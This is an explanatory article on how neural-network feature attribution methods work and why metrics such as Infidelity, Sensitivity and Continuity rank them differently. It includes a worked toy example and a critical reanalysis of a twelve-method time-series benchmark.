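# Why attribution methods rank differently under different evaluation metrics

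## What is an attribution method, and how is it scored when the right answer is unknown?

An attribution method gives each feature of a model's input a number for its importance to one output of that model. For example, a doctor who receives an automatic warning about a heartbeat may want to know which part of the recording triggered it. A neural network does not provide this information, because its output depends on thousands or millions of parameters acting together. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of features.

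To choose between attribution methods, researchers score them with evaluation metrics, formulas that turn attribution maps into a grade. The choice of metric matters a great deal. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) scored twelve methods on time series and found that none was best in every respect.

### A model, its features and an attribution map

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered by time. Each feature is the value of one channel (such as one sensor) at one time step, so a dataset with 144 channels and 62 time steps has 8,928 features per input.

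A much smaller case is enough to show the calculations. Suppose a model receives four hourly readings from a vibration sensor on a pump and returns an alarm score:

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 + 2\min(x_3, 1)$$

The value 0 stands for the pump's usual level of vibration. The third reading counts only up to a ceiling of 1, and the model ignores the fourth. For the readings (0.5, 4, 2, 1) the alarm score is 1.5 + 4 + 2 = 7.5. An attribution map is the full set of numbers that a method produces for one input. Here are three such maps for the same alarm:

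| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Saliency | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| InputXGradient | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients (zero baseline) | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Saliency ranks the first reading highest, while the other two methods rank the second reading highest. The rankings differ because the methods compute different quantities, not because of an arithmetic error.

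### Gradient-based methods

The derivative of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all features, and standard neural-network software computes it in one backward pass.

**Saliency** scores each feature by the absolute value of its derivative, $\lvert \partial f / \partial x_i \rvert$, so it doesn't show whether the feature pushes the output up or down. **InputXGradient** multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. Both depend on the slope at a single point, so they can miss a feature when the model is flat there. In the pump example, the third reading has passed its ceiling, so its slope is 0, even though returning it to its usual level would lower the alarm by 2. Sarpong and Commey give a smooth example, the function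 $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1.

**Integrated Gradients** is a remedy for this problem, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of the features, and it averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

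$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 s_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Here $s_i(\alpha)$ is the slope for feature $i$ at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. As the third reading goes from 0 to 2, its slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is $1 \times 2 = 2$. The scores of all features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, here 7.5, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

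The baseline is a real choice. If the reference for the second reading were 4 instead of 0, that reading would contribute nothing to the alarm. **GradientShap** avoids dependence on a single baseline by drawing many of them from the data distribution $D$ and averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced this formula under the name Expected Gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) treat the two names as synonyms in *Captum*, a paper on a software library for attribution.

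*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced **Guided Backpropagation**, which changes the backward pass. Many networks consist of units that let positive values through and turn negative values into zero. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the method blocks the backward signal at every unit that had a negative activation in the forward pass or receives a negative signal in the backward pass. The resulting maps look cleaner, but they are no longer the model's gradient.

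### Perturbation-based methods

Methods in the other family alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. Most of them don't need access to the model's internals, but they have to run the model many times.

**FeatureAblation** replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records the drop in the model's output, $f(x) - f(x_{[i \to x'_i]})$. **Occlusion** does the same with a sliding window of neighbouring features. The size of the window affects the result. For images, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows maps that concentrate on the main subject only when the window is large.

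Removing features one by one becomes awkward when they work together. Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so FeatureAblation gives each a score of 1, and the scores sum to twice the output. The **Shapley value**, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the credit differently. It adds the features to the baseline in every possible order and averages the change that each feature brings on arrival:

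$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{\lvert S \rvert!\,(d - \lvert S \rvert - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. In the product example, the feature added second causes the whole change, so each feature receives one half. Exact calculation requires $2^d$ evaluations, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 features. ShapleyValueSampling therefore uses a random sample of orders, and KernelShap estimates the values with a weighted regression.

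**LIME** also relies on regression. It switches random groups of features off, notes the outputs, and fits a simple (usually linear) model $g$ to them by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ lists which features are on, $x_z$ is the resulting input, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to inputs close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. Mercier and colleagues classify LIME and the two Shapley estimators as "miscellaneous", although all three perturb the input.

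**Dynamask**, from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, is designed for time series. It learns a mask with one number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for each feature $i$ at each time $t$. In one version the mask blends the actual value with a moving average $\mu_{t,i}$ of its neighbours in time:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

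A mask value of 1 leaves the reading unchanged, and a value of 0 blurs it into its surroundings. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) summarises the aim as hiding as much of the input as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original. The training loss therefore has an error term for the shift in the prediction and an area term, $\lVert \mathrm{vecsort}(M) - r_a \rVert^2$. The area term compares the sorted mask values with $r_a$, a list in which a fraction $a$ of the entries are ones and the rest zeros, which pushes the mask values close to 0 or 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar tune $a$ for each input. The fitting procedure uses gradients to adjust the mask, but the error term measures how the perturbed input changes the prediction.

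### Slopes and contributions

Within both families, methods differ in what their maps contain, and this difference matters more for evaluation than the family does. Some maps contain slopes, which are the change in output per unit of change in the feature. Others contain contributions, which are the part of the output that the method assigns to the feature's actual value, relative to a baseline.

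Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a model of two investments, where capital after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the contributions are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, and the first ranks higher. Both attributions are correct, since the slopes show where to put additional money and the contributions show where the capital came from. They call the slopes "local" attributions and the contributions "global" ones, and consider the global kind usually more desirable as an explanation. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) goes further and judges plain gradients unsuitable for explaining individual effects. In its regression test, gradients gave three features with linear effects a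 score of about one, whatever the features' values were.

| Method | Family | What the map contains | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Gradient | Slopes, without sign | None |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient | Modified slopes | None |
| InputXGradient | Gradient | Contributions | Zero, implicitly |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Contributions | One |
| GradientShap | Gradient | Contributions | Many, from the data |
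| FeatureAblation, Occlusion | Perturbation | Contributions | One |
| LIME, KernelShap, ShapleyValueSampling | Perturbation (elsewhere "miscellaneous") | Contributions | Usually one |
| Dynamask | Perturbation | Mask values from 0 to 1 | Neighbouring values |

Dynamask fits neither description well. Its scores are not in units of the model's output, and a mask value of 0.9 is not the amount that a feature contributed.

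### Why there is usually no correct map to compare with

Nobody has a list of the true importance of each feature in a trained network, so attribution maps cannot be compared with one. Networks combine features in non-linear ways, and there is more than one defensible way to split a joint effect. Even for the product model above, whose whole formula is known, Integrated Gradients returns (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey regard each answer as valid for its own baseline.

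Human judgement is a poor substitute for a known right answer. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that highlights the road would be accurate, but it would score lower against a box that a person drew around the car. It is also hard, as Ancona and colleagues point out, to tell an error of the method from an error of the model. If a map highlights something absurd, the network may really have relied on it.

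Researchers can construct artificial tasks where the relevant features are known. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using images generated by rules. They could use only very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

### What the metrics measure

Without a reference map, metrics measure properties that a good map should have, most commonly faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines *faithfulness*, also called fidelity, as how accurately an explanation describes what the model does with a particular input. *Robustness* means that the map changes little when the input changes slightly. *Simplicity* means that a person can read the map easily, for instance because it is smooth or marks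 only a few features. Only faithfulness directly concerns the map's accuracy. A map with identical scores everywhere would be perfectly robust and smooth, whatever its accuracy.

**Infidelity** is a faithfulness metric, and lower is better. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for a map $\Phi$ as

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu_I}\left[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\right]$$

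The evaluator subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input. The term $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the change in output that the map predicts, the bracket after it is the actual change in the model's output, and the metric is the mean squared difference between the two. The evaluator chooses the distribution $\mu_I$ of perturbations, which may, for example, add noise or reset random groups of features to a baseline. Suppose the perturbation in the pump example resets one of the four readings to zero, each with equal probability. Saliency predicts the effect of the first, second and fourth resets exactly. For the third, it predicts 0 but the true change is 2, so the squared difference is 4 and the Infidelity, averaged over the four resets, is 4/4 = 1.

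This formula is meant for slope maps. A contribution map already includes the size of the feature, so multiplying it by $I$ counts that size twice. For contribution maps, Kokhlikyan and colleagues replace $I$ with a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the evaluator reset. Integrated Gradients then scores a perfect 0 on the pump, whereas the same map would score about 37 with the unadjusted formula. Yeh and colleagues still advise comparing slope maps and contribution maps separately, because they capture different aspects of the model.

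**Deletion and Insertion** are faithfulness metrics that use only the order of the features. For Deletion, the evaluator removes features from the most to the least important and tracks the output. A good map should make the output fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. For Insertion, the evaluator starts from an input without information and restores features in the same order, and a large area is better. With $x^{-k}$ for the input without its top $k$ features and $x^{+k}$ for the input with only those features, the areas are approximately

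$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{-k}), \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{+k})$$

Integrated Gradients ranks the pump's readings in the order 2, 3, 1, 4. Removing them in that order lowers the alarm from 7.5 to 3.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, and these last four values average 1.25. Saliency ranks the readings in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, with a tie broken by time. Removing them in that order gives 6, 2, 0 and 0, which average 2.

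A removed feature has to be replaced with something. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced the two metrics for images, use a constant colour for Deletion and start Insertion from a blurred picture. They warn that a classifier may label an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. For time series, *TimeREISE* (2022) starts Insertion from a sample of mean values. It tracks classification accuracy over a dataset, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability of one class.

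**Sensitivity** is a robustness metric, and lower is better. It is the largest change in the map within a small distance $r$ of the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS} = \max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x) \rVert$$

In practice the evaluator tries several random neighbours $y$ and keeps the largest change. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also divide by the length of the original map, $\lVert \Phi(f,x) \rVert$, so that methods that produce large values are not penalised. For the pump, with $r$ = 0.1 and no division, Saliency scores 0, because the slopes do not change near this input. Integrated Gradients scores 0.3. If the third reading were 1.05 instead of 2, a small step could take it below the ceiling, the slope for that reading would jump from 0 to 2, and Saliency would score 2.

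**Continuity** is a simplicity metric, and again lower is better, despite the name. Mercier and colleagues take the absolute difference between the attributions $a$ at neighbouring time steps and average it over all $T$ steps and $C$ channels:

$$\mathrm{Continuity} = \frac{1}{C(T-1)}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lvert a_{t+1,c} - a_{t,c} \rvert$$

A smooth map is easier to read, but smoothness is an assumption about the data. One dataset in *Time to Focus* contains single-point anomalies, where an accurate map should have a spike.

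### Ranking reversal and rank correlation

The scores for the pump are as follows.

| Metric | Better | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (version for each kind of map) | Lower | 1 | 0 |
| Deletion | Lower | 2 | 1.25 |
| Insertion | Higher | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Sensitivity | Lower | 0 | 0.3 |
| Continuity | Lower | 1 | 2.17 |

Integrated Gradients scores better on the three faithfulness metrics, and Saliency on the other two. This is a ranking reversal, which occurs when two metrics, or two settings of one metric, rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Differences in scale do not explain the reversal here, because Saliency still has the better Continuity when each map is divided by its largest value (0.33 against 0.54, where lower is better).

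Shanklin and colleagues formally define two faithfulness criteria as "rank-non-equivalent" if, for at least one model, input and pair of explanations $e$ and $e'$, one criterion scores $e$ above $e'$ and the other scores $e'$ above $e$. Benchmarks usually compare methods by their average scores over many inputs, so a reversal on one input may not show up in the averages.

Rank correlation describes the agreement between two whole rankings. Spearman's rho for $n$ methods without ties is

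$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $j$. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the opposite order. Take four methods under two metrics:

| Method | Rank under one metric | Rank under the other | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |

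The squared differences sum to 12, and rho is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. B, C and D keep their order and only A has moved, although a rho this close to zero suggests that the two rankings are nearly unrelated. If the metrics swapped only the top two methods, rho would be 0.8 even though the winner had changed. The meaning of rho also depends on what a study ranks. Mercier and colleagues use Spearman's rho to compare the order of features in two attribution maps, whereas Tomsett and colleagues use it to test whether two metrics rise and fall together across images.

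## What did Mercier et al. find when they scored twelve methods on time series?

Mercier and colleagues found reversals like the one in the pump example when they scored attribution methods on trained neural networks. Gradient-based methods were the fastest and did slightly better on Infidelity, while perturbation-based methods did better on Sensitivity and Continuity. In the published scores, the differences in Sensitivity are large, but many of the differences in Infidelity are so small that random error could have produced them.

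### The experiment

Mercier and colleagues tested the eleven methods described above and FeaturePermutation, which works like FeatureAblation but shuffles a feature's values among the inputs in a batch instead of replacing them with a baseline. Five of the twelve are gradient-based, four are perturbation-based (FeatureAblation, FeaturePermutation, Occlusion and Dynamask), and three are classed as miscellaneous (LIME and the two Shapley estimators).

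Five of the six datasets come from the UEA & UCR repository, a public collection of time series for testing classifiers. The sixth, Anomaly, is synthetic, and a single unusual point can change the correct label of a series.

| Dataset | Content | Time steps × channels | Classes | F1, full test set | F1, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Synthetic signals | 50 × 3 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
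| CharacterTrajectories | Pen movements | 182 × 3 | 20 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ECG5000 | Heartbeats | 140 × 1 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FaceDetection | Brain signals | 62 × 144 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| FordA | Engine noise | 500 × 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll (UWave) | Hand gestures | 945 × 1 | 8 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

For each dataset, Mercier and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, adapted to one-dimensional signals. It has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The F1 score in the table measures how well each network classifies, and the best possible score is 1. The FaceDetection network is weak, since random guessing between two classes of equal size would score about 0.5.

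To limit computation, the benchmark uses only 100 test inputs per dataset, in the same class proportions as the full test set. The researchers standardised the data to a mean of zero, so the baseline of zeros represents an average signal.

They also left the methods untuned, because tuning requires knowledge about the data that a user may not have. This treats all methods alike but puts those with influential settings at a disadvantage. LIME's results depend on how many perturbed samples it draws, and Dynamask's depend on the fraction of the input it is set to highlight. Mercier and colleagues expect Dynamask to do better when the user knows that fraction. They changed one default, cutting Dynamask's fitting from 1,000 rounds to 100 to save time, and report that this did not change its overall results. The rankings therefore reflect how the methods perform without tuning, which may differ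 from how well each can perform.

### How much of the input restores the prediction?

The first comparison resembles Insertion and starts from a signal of zeros. The score is the percentage of data points that the evaluator must restore before the network gives its original prediction for 90% of the inputs. A lower percentage is better because it means the map ranked the decisive points near the top.

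| Method | Anomaly | Character-Trajectories | ECG5000 | Face-Detection | FordA | UWave | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 34 | 32 | 48 | 88 | 20 | 37.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 17 | 13 | 2 | 33 | 11 | 12.8 |
| InputXGradient | 1 | 16 | 18 | 26 | 69 | 12 | 23.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 12 | 11 | 63 | 70 | 12 | 28.2 |
| GradientShap | 1 | 15 | 15 | 60 | 69 | 12 | 28.7 |
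| FeatureAblation | 1 | 15 | 6 | 25 | 44 | 26 | 19.5 |
| FeaturePermutation | 1 | 15 | 6 | 25 | 44 | 26 | 19.5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 19 | 9 | 16 | 43 | 33 | 20.2 |
| Dynamask | 1 | 55 | 18 | 100 | 50 | 61 | 47.5 |
| LIME | 1 | 15 | 8 | 49 | 79 | 13 | 27.5 |
| KernelShap | 1 | 15 | 8 | 70 | 90 | 16 | 33.3 |
| ShapleyValueSampling | 1 | 12 | 10 | 68 | 65 | 9 | 27.5 |

Mercier and colleagues conclude that perturbation-based methods did better overall, but this depends heavily on the dataset. On UWave, every gradient-based method does better than every perturbation-based one, needing 11 to 20% of the data compared with 26 to 61%. The gradient-based methods also all do better when the required agreement is 95%. On FordA the order is nearly the opposite. All four perturbation-based methods need 50% of the data or less, while all the gradient-based methods except Guided Backpropagation need at least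 69%.

Which family has the better average also depends on whether Dynamask is included. With Dynamask, the perturbation-based family leads only on ECG5000 and FordA. Without it, the family also leads on CharacterTrajectories and FaceDetection. Dynamask does badly here because it gives most points a score close to 0 or 1, so it barely ranks the points within each group. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based method, has the best overall mean.

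A stricter threshold can change the order too. On ECG5000, FeatureAblation needs 6% of the data for 90% agreement, while InputXGradient needs 18%. For full agreement, FeatureAblation needs 60% and InputXGradient only 42%. The full-agreement figures are less reliable because each depends on the single input, out of 100, whose prediction is hardest to restore.

In a related test, Mercier et al. first added the points that each method rated least important and tracked the network's accuracy. With a good map, accuracy should stay low for as long as possible. With LIME, Saliency and Dynamask, it was higher than expected on ECG5000, FordA and UWave, which suggests that these methods gave low scores to useful points.

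### Infidelity, Sensitivity, Continuity and runtime

The next table summarizes the scores for the other three metrics. For Sensitivity and Continuity, it gives the mean over the six datasets. For Infidelity, it gives each method's mean rank, where 1 is best, because scores are about 0.001 on FaceDetection and over 11 on UWave, so UWave would dominate a plain average. The mean ranks exclude FaceDetection, where every method scored 0.0013 or 0.0014.

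| Method | Infidelity (mean rank) | Sensitivity (mean score) | Continuity (mean score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 5.6 | 0.147 | 0.110 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 7.6 | 0.120 | 0.082 |
| InputXGradient | 5.4 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.2 | 0.103 | 0.064 |
| GradientShap | 3.4 | 0.927 | 0.065 |
| FeatureAblation | 8.0 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| FeaturePermutation | 6.6 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
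| Occlusion | 5.2 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Dynamask | 10.2 | 0.000 | 0.014 |
| LIME | 6.2 | 0.726 | 0.066 |
| KernelShap | 9.6 | 0.848 | 0.143 |
| ShapleyValueSampling | 5.0 | 0.497 | 0.064 |

GradientShap has the best mean rank on Infidelity and the worst mean score on Sensitivity. Dynamask is last on Infidelity and first on the other two metrics.

The methods' Infidelity scores differ little. On average, the worst method's score is 7.2% higher than the best method's. The gap is widest on CharacterTrajectories (15.8%) and narrowest on FordA (3.4%).

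Mercier and colleagues report that the perturbation-based methods are smoother than the gradient-based ones on Continuity. Most of that advantage comes from Occlusion and Dynamask. Occlusion's sliding window makes neighbouring points share part of their score, and Dynamask's training loss penalises rapid changes over time. FeatureAblation has no such smoothing, and its mean of 0.063 is level with InputXGradient and Integrated Gradients.

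The gradient-based methods run faster. *TimeREISE* explains that the number of passes Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients need does not depend on the number of input features, whereas FeatureAblation and Occlusion need more passes as the input grows. FaceDetection, with 8,928 features per input, took 41 times as long as Anomaly, which has 150, and four times as long as the other five datasets together. Mercier and colleagues consider KernelShap and ShapleyValueSampling nearly impossible to use in real time.

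They also checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned by replacing the trained weights of some layers with random values, which should change the map considerably. When they randomised the upper layers, the rank correlation with the original map fell by 0.5 or more for most methods but stayed high for Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation had restored predictions most efficiently, yet its maps depended least on the upper layers, so a user who looked at only one of these tests would form a very different opinion of it depending on which test it was.

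Mercier et al. conclude that no method or family of methods was outstanding in every respect, and that the choice of method should depend on the use. They recommend gradient-based methods where speed matters and perturbation-based methods where a person has to read the maps. They rate the methods on seven aspects in a summary table, and no method gets a plus on more than four. Baer et al. (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, cite the benchmark for the finding that no method is best throughout.

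Mercier et al. are inconsistent about Infidelity, however. They call gradient-based methods "superb" on this metric in the abstract and superior in the conclusion, but in the results section they write that no family is superior, and a table caption describes the gradient-based methods as only slightly better. Mercier's doctoral thesis, *TimeFrame* (2023), repeats both views and the same scores.

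### One reversal in full

CharacterTrajectories has the widest relative gap in Infidelity, so it should give the clearest ranking. The table below orders the twelve methods by Infidelity and also lists their Sensitivity ranks. FeatureAblation and FeaturePermutation tie for third on Sensitivity, so both are ranked 3.5.

| Method | Infidelity | Rank | Sensitivity | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
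| Saliency | 1.0921 | 1 | 0.1126 | 6 | 25 |
| GradientShap | 1.1408 | 2 | 0.6610 | 11 | 81 |
| InputXGradient | 1.1475 | 3 | 0.1017 | 5 | 4 |
| FeatureAblation | 1.1513 | 4 | 0.0360 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 1.1584 | 5 | 0.4986 | 10 | 25 |
| FeaturePermutation | 1.1654 | 6 | 0.0360 | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.1665 | 7 | 0.1531 | 8 | 1 |
| ShapleyValueSampling | 1.1671 | 8 | 0.3917 | 9 | 1 |
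| KernelShap | 1.1802 | 9 | 0.9405 | 12 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.2064 | 10 | 0.1144 | 7 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 1.2078 | 11 | 0.0167 | 2 | 81 |
| Dynamask | 1.2650 | 12 | 0.0000 | 1 | 121 |

Dynamask moves from last place to first, Occlusion from 11th to 2nd, and GradientShap from 2nd to 11th. The squared differences sum to 363.5, so the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 363.5}{12 \times 143} \approx -0.27$$

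The twelve methods form 66 pairs, and Infidelity and Sensitivity rank 40 of those pairs in opposite orders. Saliency ranks first on Infidelity but sixth on Sensitivity.

The two rankings look unrelated, and the data do not show that a method has to do worse on one metric to do better on the other. Dynamask alone accounts for a third of the sum, and without it the correlation is about −0.05. On the other four datasets where Infidelity scores differ visibly, the correlation lies between −0.36 (FordA) and 0.19 (UWave). With twelve methods, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The lack of a clear trade-off agrees with the theory, since Yeh and colleagues show that the right amount of smoothing can improve a map on both metrics at once.

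### Are the Infidelity differences larger than the noise?

Two rankings can look unrelated because the metrics measure different things or because one ranking is largely random. The benchmark includes an unintended test of the second explanation.

FeatureAblation and FeaturePermutation have the same scores in every column for prediction agreement, Sensitivity and Continuity. Many of these 30 pairs of scores match to four decimal places, so the two methods' maps must be almost the same. Mercier and colleagues also describe the two as very similar, but they do not explain why different procedures give such close results.

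On ECG5000, FeaturePermutation has an Infidelity of 0.7949 and ranks 2nd of the twelve methods, while FeatureAblation has an Infidelity of 0.8459 and ranks last. The difference of 0.0510 is about 91% of the 0.0562 gap between the best and worst methods. Yet the two methods probably produce nearly identical maps, which should have nearly identical Infidelity.

The most likely cause is sampling, since an evaluator can try only a limited number of random perturbations. Mercier and colleagues used 100 perturbed samples for each method. They fixed their random seeds, which makes the experiment repeatable but does not guarantee that the perturbations were the same for every method. If they differed between the two methods, the same map could receive different scores. Other evaluations can have the same problem. Captum's *Metrics*, the documentation of a widely used attribution library, lists a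 default of only ten random perturbations per input for both Infidelity and Sensitivity. Mercier and colleagues do not say which software they used.

The formula for Infidelity makes such noise more plausible. If the output changes predicted from a map are small compared with the actual ones, the score is close to the mean squared actual change, whatever the map contains. A map of zeros would receive exactly that score. This would explain why twelve very different methods score within a few percent of one another. A few unusually strong perturbations could then raise a method's score by more than a better map could lower it.

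Mercier and colleagues do not make this argument. It is an inference from their tables, and ECG5000 is its most extreme case. The comparison on the other datasets is less dramatic:

| Dataset | FeatureAblation | FeaturePermutation | Gap | Best-to-worst gap, all methods | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 2.3859 | 2.4015 | 0.0156 | 0.1326 | 12% |
| CharacterTrajectories | 1.1513 | 1.1654 | 0.0141 | 0.1729 | 8% |
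| ECG5000 | 0.8459 | 0.7949 | 0.0510 | 0.0562 | 91% |
| FordA | 1.3869 | 1.3991 | 0.0122 | 0.0454 | 27% |
| UWave | 11.5511 | 11.5112 | 0.0399 | 0.3977 | 10% |

If all twelve scores were random draws from one normal distribution, two of them would differ, on average, by about a third of the gap between the best and worst scores. The average difference in the table is 30% of that gap, but ECG5000 raises it a great deal. On the other four datasets, the two methods are closer than two random draws would usually be. The noise is probably large enough to reorder the middle of the ranking on every dataset, and perhaps the entire ranking on ECG5000.

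In the reversal on CharacterTrajectories, the methods from 2nd to 9th place lie within 0.0394 of each other. This is less than three times the gap between the near-identical pair, so their order means little. Dynamask's last place is more credible because the method is 0.0572 behind the next one and ranks between 8th and 12th on all five datasets. Occlusion's 11th place is less credible because it ranks 3rd on Anomaly and 1st on UWave.

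The five datasets agree much more closely on how the methods rank under Sensitivity than under Infidelity. Kendall's coefficient of concordance measures this agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the rankings are the same and five unrelated rankings would average 0.2. The Infidelity rankings reach 0.31, which could reasonably be due to chance (Friedman test, p ≈ 0.11). The Sensitivity rankings score above 0.9.

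#### The case for a difference between the families

On four of the five datasets, the gradient-based methods have the better mean rank on Infidelity. This difference between the families could be real even though individual scores are noisy, because averaging over several methods cancels some of the noise.

| Dataset | Gradient-based, mean rank | Perturbation-based, mean rank | Family with lower mean score, and by how much |
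|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 5.0 | 7.5 | Gradient-based, 1.1% |
| CharacterTrajectories | 4.6 | 8.3 | Gradient-based, 4.1% |
| ECG5000 | 5.6 | 7.3 | Gradient-based, 1.1% |
| FordA | 4.8 | 9.5 | Gradient-based, 1.1% |
| UWave | 7.2 | 5.0 | Perturbation-based, 0.6% |

The gradient-based family still leads on the same four datasets without Dynamask. This pattern is the best support for the claim in the abstract, but it is weak. If the families were equally good, a given family would still lead on at least four of five datasets about 19% of the time. The average also counts FeatureAblation and FeaturePermutation as two methods, although they produce almost the same map. On ECG5000 their scores differ by 6.4%, several times the difference between the families.

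A follow-up experiment did not show the same tendency. In *TimeREISE*, three of the same researchers compared six methods on 17 datasets, using 1,000 perturbations per input and a different network, InceptionTime, which was designed for time series. The Infidelity scores were almost equal. On CharacterTrajectories, for example, they ranged from 0.1396 to 0.1399, a relative gap of 0.2%, compared with 15.8% in the earlier benchmark. The researchers found no significant difference between the methods. Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, had the worst average, but by a trivial margin.

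The additional perturbations would have reduced the sampling noise, but the new network may also have contributed to the narrower range. Either way, the advantage of gradient-based methods on Infidelity has so far appeared with only one network architecture and without confidence intervals.

The benchmark also ranks slope maps, contribution maps and Dynamask's mask values together, although Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing slopes with contributions on this metric. Even perfect measurement would not solve this problem. Mercier and colleagues also do not state how they generated the perturbations or whether they adjusted the formula for contribution maps, an adjustment that made a large difference in the pump example.

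### How solid are the Sensitivity results?

The methods differ far more in Sensitivity than in Infidelity. On CharacterTrajectories, KernelShap's Sensitivity is 56 times that of Occlusion, whereas the worst Infidelity is only 1.16 times the best. The scores come from a single input per dataset, which is normally a serious weakness, but the high agreement between datasets makes up for much of it. Occlusion, FeatureAblation and FeaturePermutation scored lower in Sensitivity than nearly all the gradient-based methods on every dataset. *TimeREISE* reports the same pattern from 100 inputs per dataset. Occlusion and FeatureAblation averaged 0.064 each, against 0.117 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.145 for Integrated Gradients, and the differences between the methods were statistically significant.

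GradientShap, KernelShap, LIME and ShapleyValueSampling have the highest, and therefore worst, Sensitivity scores on five of the six datasets, and all four rely on random sampling. Running such a method twice on the same input with different random numbers produces two different maps, and the Sensitivity score probably includes this variation. GradientShap is the clearest example, because it differs from Integrated Gradients mainly in its random draws, yet its mean score is nine times as high. Using more samples per map, or the same random numbers for both of the inputs being compared, might lower these scores considerably without changing the method itself.

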